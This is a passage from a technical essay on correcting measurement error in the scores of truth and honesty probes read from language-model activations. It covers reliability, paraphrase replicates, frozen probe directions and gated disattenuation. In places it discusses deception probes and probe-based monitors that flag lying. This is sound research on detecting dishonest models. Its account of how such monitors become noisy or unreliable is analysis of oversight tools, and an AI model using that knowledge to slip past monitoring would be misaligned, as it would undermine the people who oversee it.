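The numerator is the stable variance times the slope on the stable value, and the denominator is the stable variance, so their ratio is the slope without attenuation. This holds even if one reading is noisier than the other.

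The choice of which reading serves as the instrument is arbitrary, and using only one arrangement wastes data. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) combine both arrangements in a single estimate in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*. When they applied their techniques to repeated surveys of Caltech students, the results of three classic experiments changed substantially.

Gillen and colleagues also warn about noisy control variables. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe score predicts lying once the familiarity of the subject is held constant, but measures familiarity poorly. The regression then removes only part of familiarity's effect and can wrongly attribute the rest to the probe score. Measuring the probe score precisely doesn't prevent this, so the researcher needs two readings of familiarity as well.

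Rescaling the scores also biases instrumental variables. Jerzak and Jessee show that if both readings have a standard deviation of 1, the plain instrumental-variables slope is too large by a factor of 1/√R, so the researcher must multiply it by the square root of the correlation between the readings. Their example is a survey of 3,059 Americans, in which four factual questions measured political knowledge and the outcome was a seven-point rating of voting as a duty. The uncorrected slope was 0.42. Splitting the questions into two halves and using one half as the instrument gave 1.14, which the extra multiplication reduced to 0.62. A full statistical model of the questions and the outcome together gave 0.67, which was closer to the uncorrected slope than to the plain instrumental-variables result.

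This method corrects slopes but not AUROC. To correct AUROC, a study with two readings can estimate the reliability within each class from the correlation between the readings, then apply the AUROC formula.

### Error in the fitted direction

All these corrections deal with noise that changes from one reading to the next, so they don't remove the errors that a badly fitted probe repeats on every reading.

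Suppose the activations for one wording of a fact are s + e, where s is the average over wordings and e is the noise from this particular wording. Let the fitted weights be w + δ, where w is the direction that unlimited training data would give and δ is the error from having too few examples. Leaving out the constant b, the score is

(w + δ)·(s + e) = w·s + δ·s + (w + δ)·e

Averaging over wordings shrinks only the last term. The middle term, δ·s, is the same for every wording of the fact, so it counts as part of the stable value and raises the apparent reliability.

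Suppose w·s alone would give a score with a variance of 1 within each class and an AUROC of 0.95. Suppose also that direction error adds an independent variance of 1 and wording noise adds a variance of 2, without changing the class gap. The observed AUROC is then 0.79. Reliability across wordings is 0.5, and correcting for it raises the AUROC to 0.88. The remaining difference from 0.95 comes from the direction error, which testing more wordings would not reveal.

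A researcher can measure this error by refitting the probe on separate training sets and comparing the scores that the fitted probes give to the same activations. Averaging the probes' scores, once they are on the same scale, reduces the error, which is probably a large part of the loss that Wu and Wei found with few labels. Refitting doesn't reveal mistakes that the training sets share, such as reliance on a length cue present in all of them.

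Noise in the training activations can also bias the probe's direction, depending on how the researcher fits the probe. The difference of means treats the activations as outcomes and averages them within each class. Random noise tends to average out, so it makes the direction less precise but doesn't bias it. Logistic regression treats the activations as predictors, so noise in them can shift the weights systematically.

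Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, explain how this works in linear regression. If Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the stable activations and Σ_U that of the noise, the average fitted weights are

(Σ_X + Σ_U)⁻¹Σ_X × the weights without noise

This matrix generalises R to many predictors. If the noise has the same pattern as the stable variation, the matrix shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so AUROC doesn't change. Otherwise it can change the probe's direction, and noise in one activation can affect the weights on all the others.

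For example, suppose belief depends on just one activation, and a second activation, which perhaps tracks familiarity, has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Both have a variance of 1. Without noise, the regression would give them weights of 1 and 0. If the first activation has noise with a variance of 1, the weights become 0.26 and 0.59, so the probe relies mostly on familiarity.

This shift is hard to correct in a probe. A researcher can estimate Σ_U from replicates, but for the 1,536 activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B it has about 1.2 million distinct entries. When there are more activations than training statements, subtracting Σ_U from the observed covariance matrix can also produce negative variances, which are impossible. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague review methods that replace the resulting matrix with the nearest valid one, and another method that needs only a limit on the size of the noise.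 They conclude that the best method depends on the problem.

The corrected weights are better for studying which activations carry belief, or for scoring averages over many wordings. The uncorrected weights work better for a monitor that scores each statement in a single wording, if its readings are as noisy as the training data, because they give less influence to the noisier activations.

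## Can a correction tell a weak truth representation from a noisy one?

A correction for measurement error can separate a weak representation from a noisy reading only if the study scores each fact several times and keeps all the scores in the units of one frozen probe (a probe fitted once and then applied unchanged). With a single score per fact, many mixtures of signal and noise fit the data equally well.

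### The problem with one reading per fact

Statisticians call this an identification problem. A statistical model is unidentified when different values of its unknowns predict exactly the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind can't show which values are right.

Suppose a probe's scores for true statements about obscure facts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.91. The curve would look the same whether all of that spread came from stable differences between facts or most of it came from random error. *inlamemi* (2024), which describes software for measurement error models, explains that a researcher can't split the observed variance into signal and error without outside knowledge of the error variance.

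Adding a noisy measurement of another kind, such as the model's stated confidence, doesn't help if everything is normally distributed. Five numbers fully describe two normal variables: two means, two variances and a covariance. But a straight-line relation between them has six unknowns: the mean and variance of the stable score, the intercept, the slope and two error variances. If both measurements have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.42, every slope from 0.42 to 2.38 fits perfectly. Error makes up none of the probe score's variance at a slope of 0.42 and 82% of it at 2.38.

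Reiersol (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, worked out the conditions under which data do determine such a line. In practice, a researcher can use four kinds of extra information:

- **Replicates.** If each fact has several readings, their disagreement gives the error variance. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) describes this as a standard solution, provided that the readings measure the same quantity on the same scale. A wording that adds 0.5 to every score is acceptable, because the researcher can subtract it. A wording that halves the class gap is not.
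- **A known error variance.** An earlier study might supply it, but a figure from famous facts may be too low for obscure ones.
- **An instrument.** A second wording of each fact can serve.
- **A non-normal stable score.** *Identification of Linear Regressions with Errors in all Variables* (2014) cites Reiersol's result that this is sufficient when there is one predictor.

Non-normality helps because a non-normal distribution contains information beyond its means and covariances. Let x be the probe score and y the stated confidence, both with their means subtracted, and suppose their errors are independent. The average of xy² is then the slope squared times the third moment of the stable score (its average cube), and the average of x²y is the slope times the same moment. Dividing the first average by the second gives the slope.

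Replicates are a much safer choice than relying on non-normal scores to make the correction, even though probe scores for true and false statements together are usually far from normal. In a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, the two groups of scores tend to be mirror images. The third moment is then close to zero, and the calculation divides one near-zero number by another. Higher moments avoid this problem but depend heavily on a few extreme scores.

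### Why reliability alone can't answer

Reliability is the stable variance divided by the total variance, so it falls when the error grows or when the stable differences shrink. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge, a language model that grades answers, and kept its error rate on yes/no verdicts at 4.72% while varying the spread in answer quality. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.01 when the answers were all equally good and 0.68 when they differed widely. When the judge's error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the spread also increased, the coefficient stayed at about 0.45. Zhu therefore recommends reporting the spread of the items next to any reliability figure.

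A smaller gap between a probe's scores for true and false statements lowers reliability calculated across both classes, even if the noise stays the same. Reliability calculated within each class misses this change because it doesn't depend on the gap. A study should therefore report the gap, the stable spread and the random spread separately.

### The gap and the spread

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a frozen truth probe has a class gap of 2.0 on known facts and a standard deviation of 0.86 within each class, and all of that spread is stable. If the scores are normally distributed within each class, AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), or 0.95. Suppose AUROC falls to 0.77 on obscure facts. A smaller gap or a larger spread could explain the drop equally well.

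| | Class gap | Standard deviation within class | AUROC, one reading | Average of 4 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Obscure facts, weaker signal | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Obscure facts, noisier reading | 2.0 | 1.91 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

In the noisier case, the added variance is 1.91² − 0.86², or 2.91. If the added error varies randomly from one wording to the next, averaging four wordings leaves a quarter of that variance, and averaging sixteen leaves a sixteenth. The weaker case has no random error for averaging to remove.

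With a frozen probe, a researcher can distinguish a gap of 0.90 from a gap of 2.0 using only one reading per fact, because random error doesn't bias the gap. The researcher needs replicates to tell whether a wider spread is random error or stable differences between facts. If the added spread were stable, for instance because the probe responded to how familiar each name was, averaging more wordings would leave AUROC at 0.77.

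Both changes can happen at once, and their effects multiply:

Φ⁻¹(obscure AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(known AUROC) = (obscure gap / known gap) × (known spread / obscure spread)

For a fall in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.77, the left side is 0.45. A gap of 1.4 and a spread of 1.34 would produce it, since 0.70 × 0.64 is 0.45. If the added spread were random, removing it would raise AUROC to 0.88, and the smaller gap would account for the remaining difference from 0.95. A correction is most useful for showing how much of the fall comes from noise, since noise and a smaller gap can both contribute.

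Some evidence suggests that a gap and a spread describe probe scores adequately. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied activations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Classifying answers by their distance from two class averages worked about as well as using a trained probe, with AUROC within 0.02. Allowing two or three centres per class made the results slightly worse, which suggests that each class forms a single cluster. This may not hold for obscure facts, because the model knows only some of them.

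#### When averaging gives the wrong impression

An improvement from averaging doesn't prove that the noise has grown. Suppose that half of the variance within each class was already random on known facts. Averaging could then help on obscure facts either because all the stable differences shrink to about a third of their size or because the random error triples.

| | Known facts | Obscure facts, signal shrinks | Obscure facts, noise grows |
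|---|---|---|---|
| Class gap | 2.0 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Stable standard deviation within class | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Random standard deviation within class | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.81 |
| Reliability within class | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AUROC, one reading | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, average of 16 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

AUROC, reliability and the benefit of averaging are the same in both obscure cases. The cases differ only in scale, with the gap and spreads in the right column about three times those in the middle column. A researcher can therefore tell the cases apart by the gap, as long as it is measured in the units of the frozen probe. Standardising the scores for each set of facts, or refitting the probe and letting its scale change, would remove this difference.

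### What each explanation predicts

The table states the four explanations for a lower AUROC on obscure facts as predictions. It uses the earlier, simpler case, where known facts have a gap of 2.0, a repeatable spread (the same in every wording) of 0.86 and no unrepeatable spread. The classes are world-true and world-false statements.

| Explanation | Class gap | Repeatable spread | Unrepeatable spread | AUROC, one reading | AUROC, average of 16 |
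|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents the truth faintly | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The probe reads a strong signal noisily | 2.0 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| The model holds false beliefs | 1.2 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The model has no belief about half the statements | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In the false-belief case, the model believes 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones. In the missing-belief case, the scores for statements the model has no belief about are centred midway between those of the other two groups, with the usual spread.

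Only measurement noise leaves the gap intact and lets averaging restore most of the lost AUROC. The other explanations all shrink the gap. False and missing beliefs also widen the repeatable spread, because each class then mixes statements that the model treats differently. But the widening is modest, and a weak representation could also have a wider spread.

Missing beliefs could also add variation that doesn't repeat between readings, since a model that knows nothing about a town may react mainly to the wording. If wording caused all the variation in scores for statements the model has no belief about, averaging sixteen readings would raise AUROC from 0.76 to 0.80. A small improvement like this is therefore weak evidence that the reading is noisy.

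A histogram of the scores is unlikely to show which explanation is right. In the false-belief case, the smaller group within each class overlaps so much with the larger one that it looks like a long tail instead of a second peak. Asking the model about each fact is more informative. If the representation is faint, the gap should remain small even among obscure facts that the model answers correctly every time. If beliefs are missing, the gap among those facts should return to about 2.0. If the model holds false beliefs, the gap should be about the normal size but reversed among facts on which it keeps giving the same wrong answer, with the false statement scoring higher.

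### A study that could tell them apart

A study could test these predictions as follows:

1. **Grade the facts.** Ask the model about each fact several times in several neutral wordings, and record which answer it repeats. Separate facts that it consistently gets right, facts on which it repeats one wrong answer, and facts on which its answers vary.
2. **Write the replicates.** Turn each fact into a true and a false statement, and write each statement in the same 16 wordings. None of these should be a wording used for grading, or the grade and the probe score could share an error.
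3. **Fit the probe and freeze it.** Train it on other facts from every grade. A probe trained only on famous facts may use a direction that suits obscure facts badly. Fit several more probes on separate training sets to measure the error in the direction.
4. **Split the variance.** Within each grade and class, subtract each wording's average from its scores. Let V be the variance among the K readings of one statement, averaged over statements, and let M be the variance of the statements' average scores. The unrepeatable variance is V, and the repeatable variance is M − V/K.
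5. **Compare the grades.** Report the class gap and both spreads for each grade, with intervals from resampling whole facts. Sixteen readings of one fact are not sixteen independent facts.
6. **Test the prediction.** Estimate the variances from four wordings, use them to predict the AUROC of an average over the other twelve, and compare this with the result.

In the noisy example, the fourth step would give V = 2.91. With four readings, M would be about 1.47, and subtracting 2.91/4 would recover the repeatable variance of 0.74. The last step checks the calculation, which can go wrong without any obvious sign. If averaging twelve new wordings helps less than predicted, the wordings probably share errors or measure slightly different things.

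A fairly small study could distinguish a gap of 2.0 from one of 0.90. With 200 true and 200 false statements about different obscure facts, a single reading of each would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.37 for the gap in the noisy case.

Subtracting each wording's average score removes shifts that affect every statement equally. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on splitting variance among several sources, counts only errors that change the order of items when the purpose is ranking, and also counts shared shifts when the level of the score matters. AUROC within one wording depends only on order, so these shifts don't affect it. The error estimate for a monitor with a fixed cut-off should include them, because a wording that raises every score will set off more alarms.

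### Which readings count as repeats?

The result of the split depends on what the researcher treats as a replicate. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest deciding this before the analysis. A condition is a replicate if researchers don't name it in the reported result and its versions are interchangeable. It is a protocol if they do name it, as in "accuracy with two worked examples", and each protocol needs its own analysis. When in doubt, Li and Ni treat the condition as a protocol.

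Their reason is that averaging can hide real differences. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 percentage points below Llama-3.2-3B with no worked examples in the prompt and 16.6 points above it with two. Averaging the two conditions put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which is far from the result in either condition.

Different wordings of a statement are the natural replicates for a truth probe, but they must express the same fact. The instructions for generating paraphrases in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) require one central proposition, the same truth conditions, no additional questions and the same spelling of the key name. Someone should still check the paraphrases. Haller and colleagues, who used typing errors and other artificial changes, note that it is hard to automate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unusual enough for their purpose.

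For deception probes, rewording a question can also change its meaning. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate version of a probe for each wording of a follow-up question, reading the model's activations as it answered. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 when the question was "Did you lie?" and 0.79 when it asked about honesty or about truthfulness. These wordings are reasonable replicates when the model deliberately lies about a well-known fact, but when it makes an honest mistake about an obscure one, "Were you being honest?" and "Was the answer truthful?" may have different correct answers.

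Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the readings agree. Two probes that each classify 80% of the same statements correctly could agree on between 60% and 100% of them. To estimate reliability, a study needs the scores for each statement.

Rewording sometimes lowers a probe's performance too much for noise to be a plausible explanation. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained an honesty direction on the original wording of TruthfulQA questions, where its AUROC was at least 0.9997. On reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model, even when the rewording only replaced individual words. For random error alone to cause this drop, the error variance would have to be more than 200 times the stable variance within each class. A much more likely explanation is that the direction depended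 on the original wording, so the gap between the classes collapsed when the wording changed.

**Repeated probe fits** are replicates for measuring error in the fitted direction, not the effect of wording. A probe can be accurate even if its direction is unstable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) had only 64 training examples for a probe with 2,049 parameters, so it refitted each probe 200 times on random resamples. It counted a direction as stable if the refitted directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Probes trained on separate examples would usually agree less, because the resamples overlap heavily with the original data.

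Layers are poor replicates because the model computes each layer from the one before, so an error at one layer often carries over to the next. Agreement between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Probes at different layers also have different units.

**Contexts** need the most care as replicates. A few neutral sentences before the statement might be harmless, but a role-play instruction or a misleading passage can change what the model treats as true. Dies and colleagues placed 100 statements about invented places before a question about a real city. The 21 models stopped accepting a median of just over half of the true city statements they had accepted before, compared with 27% when the preceding statements came from familiar fiction. A study that treated such contexts as replicates would count these changes as measurement noise.

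### Errors that every reading shares

Comparing replicates can't reveal an error that every wording shares, such as the effect of an unfamiliar name. Requiring every wording to spell the key name the same way preserves the meaning, but it also leaves this error in every replicate.

In the noisy example, suppose half of the added variance of 2.91 came from the names. The reliability within each class would appear to be 0.60 instead of 0.20, and even an unlimited number of wordings would raise AUROC only to 0.83. Researchers would find the normal gap of 2.0, so they wouldn't conclude that the representation was faint. But they could mistake the name effect for real differences in how strongly the model held its beliefs.

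Shared errors can make a measurement look more reliable than it is. When Zhu used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the observed reliability coefficient was 0.52. Independent mistakes at the same error rates would have given an average of 0.47. The observed coefficient was higher because the judge's mistakes tended to cluster in the same questions and answers.

Correlated errors can also create an association between two different measures. Li and Ni compared two scores for how difficult an image is to classify, both calculated while training a neural network. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation between the measures by 0.15. Li and Ni therefore took the two scores from separate runs. A probe study can similarly take the probe score from one set of wordings and the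 model's stated confidence from another.

More varied replicates can expose some of these errors. A study could replace a town's name with an alternative name or a description, or translate the statement, and then compare agreement among close paraphrases with agreement among distant ones. If close paraphrases agree much better, part of their agreement probably comes from shared wording. But distant versions may also disagree because the model doesn't know that the description and the name refer to the same place.

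### Does one direction mean the same for obscure facts?

A frozen probe measures truth along the same direction for famous and obscure facts. If the model represents truth along a different direction for obscure facts, the class gap will shrink even when that representation is strong. For example, a fall in the gap from 2.0 to 0.90 could result from a full-strength signal along a direction about 63 degrees from the probe's. For this reason, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting a frozen direction alongside refitted probes before concluding that a representation has changed.

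A direct check is to train one probe on known facts and another on obscure facts, then compare them. Ying and colleagues did this for different kinds of truthfulness with a weighted cosine similarity:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. It explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56%, because it gives equal weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary.

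Noise affects this comparison too. Suppose the two probes' scores correlate at 0.50. If two probes trained on separate sets of obscure facts correlate at only 0.55, and two trained on separate sets of known facts correlate at 0.90, Spearman's correction gives 0.50 / √(0.55 × 0.90), or 0.71. Much of the apparent difference in direction would then come from fitting error.

Training probes on a wider range of facts may help. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one question dataset had an AUROC of only 0.39–0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. So one direction can work for several kinds of question, even if the best direction for each kind doesn't transfer to the others. One direction may still not be enough for facts the model doesn't know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed a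 separate direction for statements that are neither true nor false to the model, and a score on the true–false axis doesn't show how far a statement lies along that other direction.

Comparisons between models are harder, because a frozen probe for one model has no meaning in another. Li and Ni measured the reliability of individual activations across training runs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. It was 0.003. After they rotated each run's activations to match the others, using separate images to find the rotation, it rose to 0.813, so the networks held much the same information in different coordinates. A study that compares class gaps across language models would need a similar alignment, or it could compare each model's obscure facts only with its own known facts.

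Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat this as a question about belief as well as measurement. One of their four standards is uniformity, which requires that the same method of reading beliefs work across subjects. They call this a pragmatic requirement. If truth lay along a different, unrelated direction for each topic, the model might still track the truth, but researchers would have no single representation to read. A better theory of where to look could restore uniformity even if the directions differed.

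### Is a belief that changes with wording noisy or weak?

Even a perfect split between repeatable and unrepeatable variation in probe scores doesn't establish what the unrepeatable part means. A blood pressure monitor can give two different readings of an unchanged patient, but a probe always gives the same score for the same activations. When the score changes with the wording, the activations have changed too. The difference in score is measurement error only if the change in activations is unrelated to what the model treats as true.

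Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard also applies here. It requires, among other things, that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief that researchers extract. They defend it partly as a requirement for measurement, because a technique that reacts to superficial features of a sentence is unreliable, but they also treat it as part of having a belief. If a model appeared to accept that seven is larger than two but to doubt that two is at most seven, they would not know what it really believed.

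There is a good case for calling the variation noise. It seems odd to say that adding a comma weakens a model's knowledge of where a town is. Coherence is also a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. If averaging sixteen wordings raises AUROC from 0.77 to 0.93, the activations must contain consistent information about the fact, and a faint or absent belief would not explain that improvement.

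The argument for calling the belief weak is that a user normally asks a question in one wording, and the model has to answer from the activations that wording produces. Information that appears only in an average over sixteen prompts can't guide the answer to any one of them. Haller and colleagues similarly interpret lower scores on reworded statements as brittle knowledge. The other evidence is suggestive at best. Dies and colleagues found rare or obscure concepts among the true statements that 15 of their 21 models withdrew, but the analysis was exploratory, and the changes came from misleading contexts rather than paraphrases.

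The disagreement is partly about words, but one part of it is open to testing. Herrmann and Levinstein also require use, which means that the model relies on the representation when it decides what to output. A study could therefore check whether the probe score and the model's answer change together:

1. For each wording of a statement, record the probe score and the difference between the model's logits for "true" and "false" when asked to judge it.
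2. Subtract each wording's average over all statements, to remove preferences that affect every statement.
3. Subtract each statement's average over all wordings, and correlate what remains of the two measures.

A correlation near zero would suggest that the probe responds to features of the wording that don't affect the model's judgement, so "measurement error" would be the right description. A strong correlation would suggest that the model's treatment of the fact changes with the wording. At a correlation of 0.6, for example, 36% of the unrepeatable variance in the score would be associated with changes in the answer.

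The two measures could still be reacting separately to the same cue. To check, the researcher could move the activations along the probe's direction by the amount that separates two wordings and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Haller and colleagues found that rewording also made the model's direct judgements less accurate, so some real change in the model is plausible. But they compared averages for whole datasets, which can't show whether the probe and the model go wrong on the same statements.

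The distinction affects how much to trust a corrected AUROC. Suppose a model treats a true statement as true in 80% of wordings and as false in the rest. A probe that averaged sixteen wordings would almost always classify the statement as believed, but in one conversation out of five the model would still answer as if the statement were false.

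## What happens to the correction when reliability is low?

A correction for measurement error divides by an estimated reliability or its square root, so it becomes unstable as reliability approaches zero. Researchers most want a correction for poorly known facts, but reliability is likely to be lowest there because the signal may be weaker and the reading noisier.

When reliability is low, an error of a given size in estimating it changes the correction more. The AUROC correction multiplies Φ⁻¹(AUROC) by 1/√R, where R is the reliability. Underestimating R by 0.1 raises the multiplier from 1.12 to 1.20 when R is really 0.8, but from 2.24 to 3.16 when R is really 0.2.

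Reliability can be very low in practice. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models' judgements about AI in different occupations with workers' ratings. Splitting the raters for each occupation into random halves gave a reliability of only 0.093 for the occupation averages. Even an error-free score would then correlate with these averages at no more than √0.093, or 0.30. Given the interval for the agreement between halves, this ceiling could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40, and the paper stresses that it depends on the classical assumptions.

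### How often the estimate fails

The usual estimate of the reliability of a fact's average reading is 1 − MSW/MSB. MSW is the variance among readings of the same fact, averaged over facts, and MSB is the variance of the facts' averages multiplied by K, the number of readings per fact. The estimate is negative when MSW exceeds MSB, which can happen if readings of the same fact disagree more than expected or the facts' averages happen to lie close together.

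Li and Ni use an exact formula for how the estimate varies between studies:

estimated reliability = 1 − (1 − true reliability) × F

Here F is a random number drawn from an F distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent estimates of the same variance. Its two parameters are N(K − 1) and N − 1. The formula assumes that stable values and errors are normally distributed and that readings are equally noisy for every fact.

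Suppose each fact has two readings, and the true reliability of their average is 0.2. The reliability estimate is zero or negative whenever F is at least 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the correction is then undefined. This happens in 22% of studies with 50 facts, 13% with 100 facts, and 0.6% with 500.

Positive reliability estimates can mislead too. In the middle half of these 50-fact studies, the estimate lies between 0.03 and 0.34. An observed AUROC of 0.65 is corrected to 0.99 using the lower estimate and 0.75 using the higher one, while the true value is 0.81. A corrected correlation can exceed 1, which shows that something is wrong, but the AUROC formula never returns more than 1, so a reliability estimate that is far too low just makes the probe look nearly perfect.

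Adding more wordings per fact keeps the estimate away from zero better than adding more facts does. The table shows three ways to divide 400 readings, assuming a single reading has a reliability of 0.11.

| Facts | Wordings per fact | Reliability of the average | Chance of an estimate at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

An AUROC based on 50 facts has a wide margin of error, however well the study measures each fact.

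### Correlations above 1

Li and Ni found the problem in real data when they corrected the correlation between their two image-difficulty scores. EL2N measures the size of a neural network's error on an image early in training, and dynamic uncertainty measures how much the network's probability for the right answer fluctuates during training. The images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with about 500 training images in each. Li and Ni ran the training twice, with different random seeds, to get two readings of each score.

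Spearman's correction gave a correlation with magnitude above 1 in 70 of the 100 classes. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and the lowest was −0.06. The largest corrected correlation was about 24,000. This figure depends on the tiny minimum that Li and Ni set for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Low reliability may not explain all 70 cases. Both scores came from the same two runs, and their errors within a run are correlated at 0.28. If both reliabilities were 0.2, these shared errors would add 0.8 × 0.28, or 0.22, to the observed correlation. The correction would then divide by 0.2, increasing the added amount to 1.12, enough to push almost any positive correlation above 1.

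Using separate runs for the correlation and the reliabilities removes the link between numerator and denominator, but the denominator can still be close to zero. Li and Ni prove that even with separate runs, the correction's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) is infinite. They consider only cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive, so negative estimates don't cause this.

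The correction multiplies by 1/√R̂, where R̂ is the estimated reliability, so the squared error grows roughly in proportion to 1/R̂. In the 50-fact example, R̂ has about a 1% chance of falling between 0 and 0.01, and about a 0.1% chance of falling between 0 and 0.001. Each tenfold step towards zero is therefore ten times less likely, but it makes 1/R̂ ten times larger. Estimates from 0.001 to 0.01 add about 2.4 to the average of 1/R̂, and those from 0.0001 to 0.001 add about 2.4 again. This continues for every further step towards zero, so the average is infinite.

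The proof that the average error is infinite mainly requires that the chance of an estimate falling in a small interval just above zero be at least proportional to the interval's width. The data don't have to be normal. In practice, near-zero estimates become exponentially rarer as a study adds facts, so the correction can almost always work in a large study even though its average error is infinite.

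A researcher could cap corrected correlations at 1. This makes the error finite, but it turns many meaningless results into apparently perfect correlations. In Li and Ni's main simulation, which had 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, the mean squared error was 0.52 with the capped correction and 0.12 with no correction.

### Correcting only when the reliability is clear

Li and Ni propose a more cautious procedure, which they call gated disattenuation:

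1. Test whether each reliability is above zero, usually at the 10% significance level. The test passes if MSB/MSW exceeds the matching cut-off from an F distribution.
2. If either test fails, report the uncorrected correlation and state that the data did not support a correction.
3. If both pass, replace each estimated reliability with an upper confidence bound, 1 − (1 − R̂)/q, where q is the value that F exceeds 10% of the time.
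4. If the correlation uses a different number of readings from the reliability, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
5. Divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut the result back to the range from −1 to 1 if necessary.

The upper bounds are there to make the correction smaller, because without them the procedure would correct too much whenever an estimate passed the test but fell below the true reliability. In a separate simulation with 500 items, leaving the bounds out raised the mean squared error from 0.046 to 0.063.

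Li and Ni compared the methods in simulations where the true correlation was 0.4, each item had three readings, and the average of the three had a reliability of 0.2. The middle columns give mean squared error.

| Items | No correction | Spearman, cut back to 1 | Gated correction | Runs in which the gate declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
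| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

With 500 items, the gated correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The typical error therefore fell from 0.32 to 0.22, which was still about half the size of the correlation being measured. With 100 items or fewer, the procedure mostly did nothing.

Declining to correct avoids absurd results, but the uncorrected figure can be far too low. In these simulations, noise shrinks a true correlation of 0.4 to about 0.08 on average. A reader who took 0.08 as the answer would conclude that the two measures were almost unrelated. Li and Ni also tried to compute an interval for the true correlation. At a reliability of 0.2, its average width was about 1.9, almost the whole range from −1 to 1, so the data contained very little information about the true correlation.

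Gating the correction does the most harm when the true association is strong, as it might be for a good probe. With 50 items and a true correlation of 0.8, the gated correction had an error of 0.42, barely below the 0.43 of no correction. Another method sets a minimum for the reliabilities, which it chooses by simulating new data from the study's estimates. Its error was 0.29, but it did worse than no correction when the true correlation was 0.4 and there were 100 items or fewer.

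Li and Ni designed the procedure for correlations, but the same steps could limit a correction of AUROC. In the 50-fact example, the test passes only if the estimated reliability is above 0.31, which happens in 31% of studies when the true value is 0.2. When it passes, the upper bound on reliability is at least 0.52. An observed AUROC of 0.65 would therefore stay at 0.65 or rise to at most 0.70, well short of the 0.81 the probe would reach without noise. This figure would be cautiously low and would leave the strength of the signal largely uncertain.

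On all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, the procedure raised the correlation between the two difficulty scores from 0.64 to 0.88. This time Li and Ni took the two scores from different runs and the reliabilities from two further runs. Another estimator gave 0.93, and Spearman's formula gave 0.89 to 0.98 depending on how they assigned the four runs. The methods roughly agree, but nobody knows the true correlation here, so we can judge their accuracy only from the simulations.

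#### What the guarantee requires

With each bound set at the 10% level, the gated result has at least an 80% chance of being no larger in magnitude than a correction using the true reliabilities. This guarantee assumes that the stable values and errors are normally distributed and that the errors have the same variance for every item. The cap on the size of the correction follows from algebra and holds for any data.

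The guarantee is weaker when noise differs between items. Li and Ni check for such differences by calculating the rank correlation between each item's average score and the variance of its readings. In simulations, bounds meant to cover the true reliability 90% of the time did so 88% to 90% of the time when this correlation was below about 0.5, but only 79% to 84% of the time when it was near 0.74, the value for EL2N on a similar image collection. When the correlation is above 0.5, the procedure therefore also computes a bound by resampling items and uses the larger of the two bounds.

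This check could miss unequal noise in a truth probe. Suppose that statements the model doesn't know get middling scores that vary a lot with wording, while known true and known false statements get stable scores at opposite ends. Noise would then be highest in the middle of the score range, and the rank correlation could be close to zero. Running the check separately on true and false statements would make the pattern easier to see.

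### Corrections of other measurements taken from models

No published study appears to have corrected an honesty probe's scores for measurement error on facts the model knows poorly. Researchers have corrected several other measurements taken from models, but checking the corrected figures against other evidence gave mixed results.

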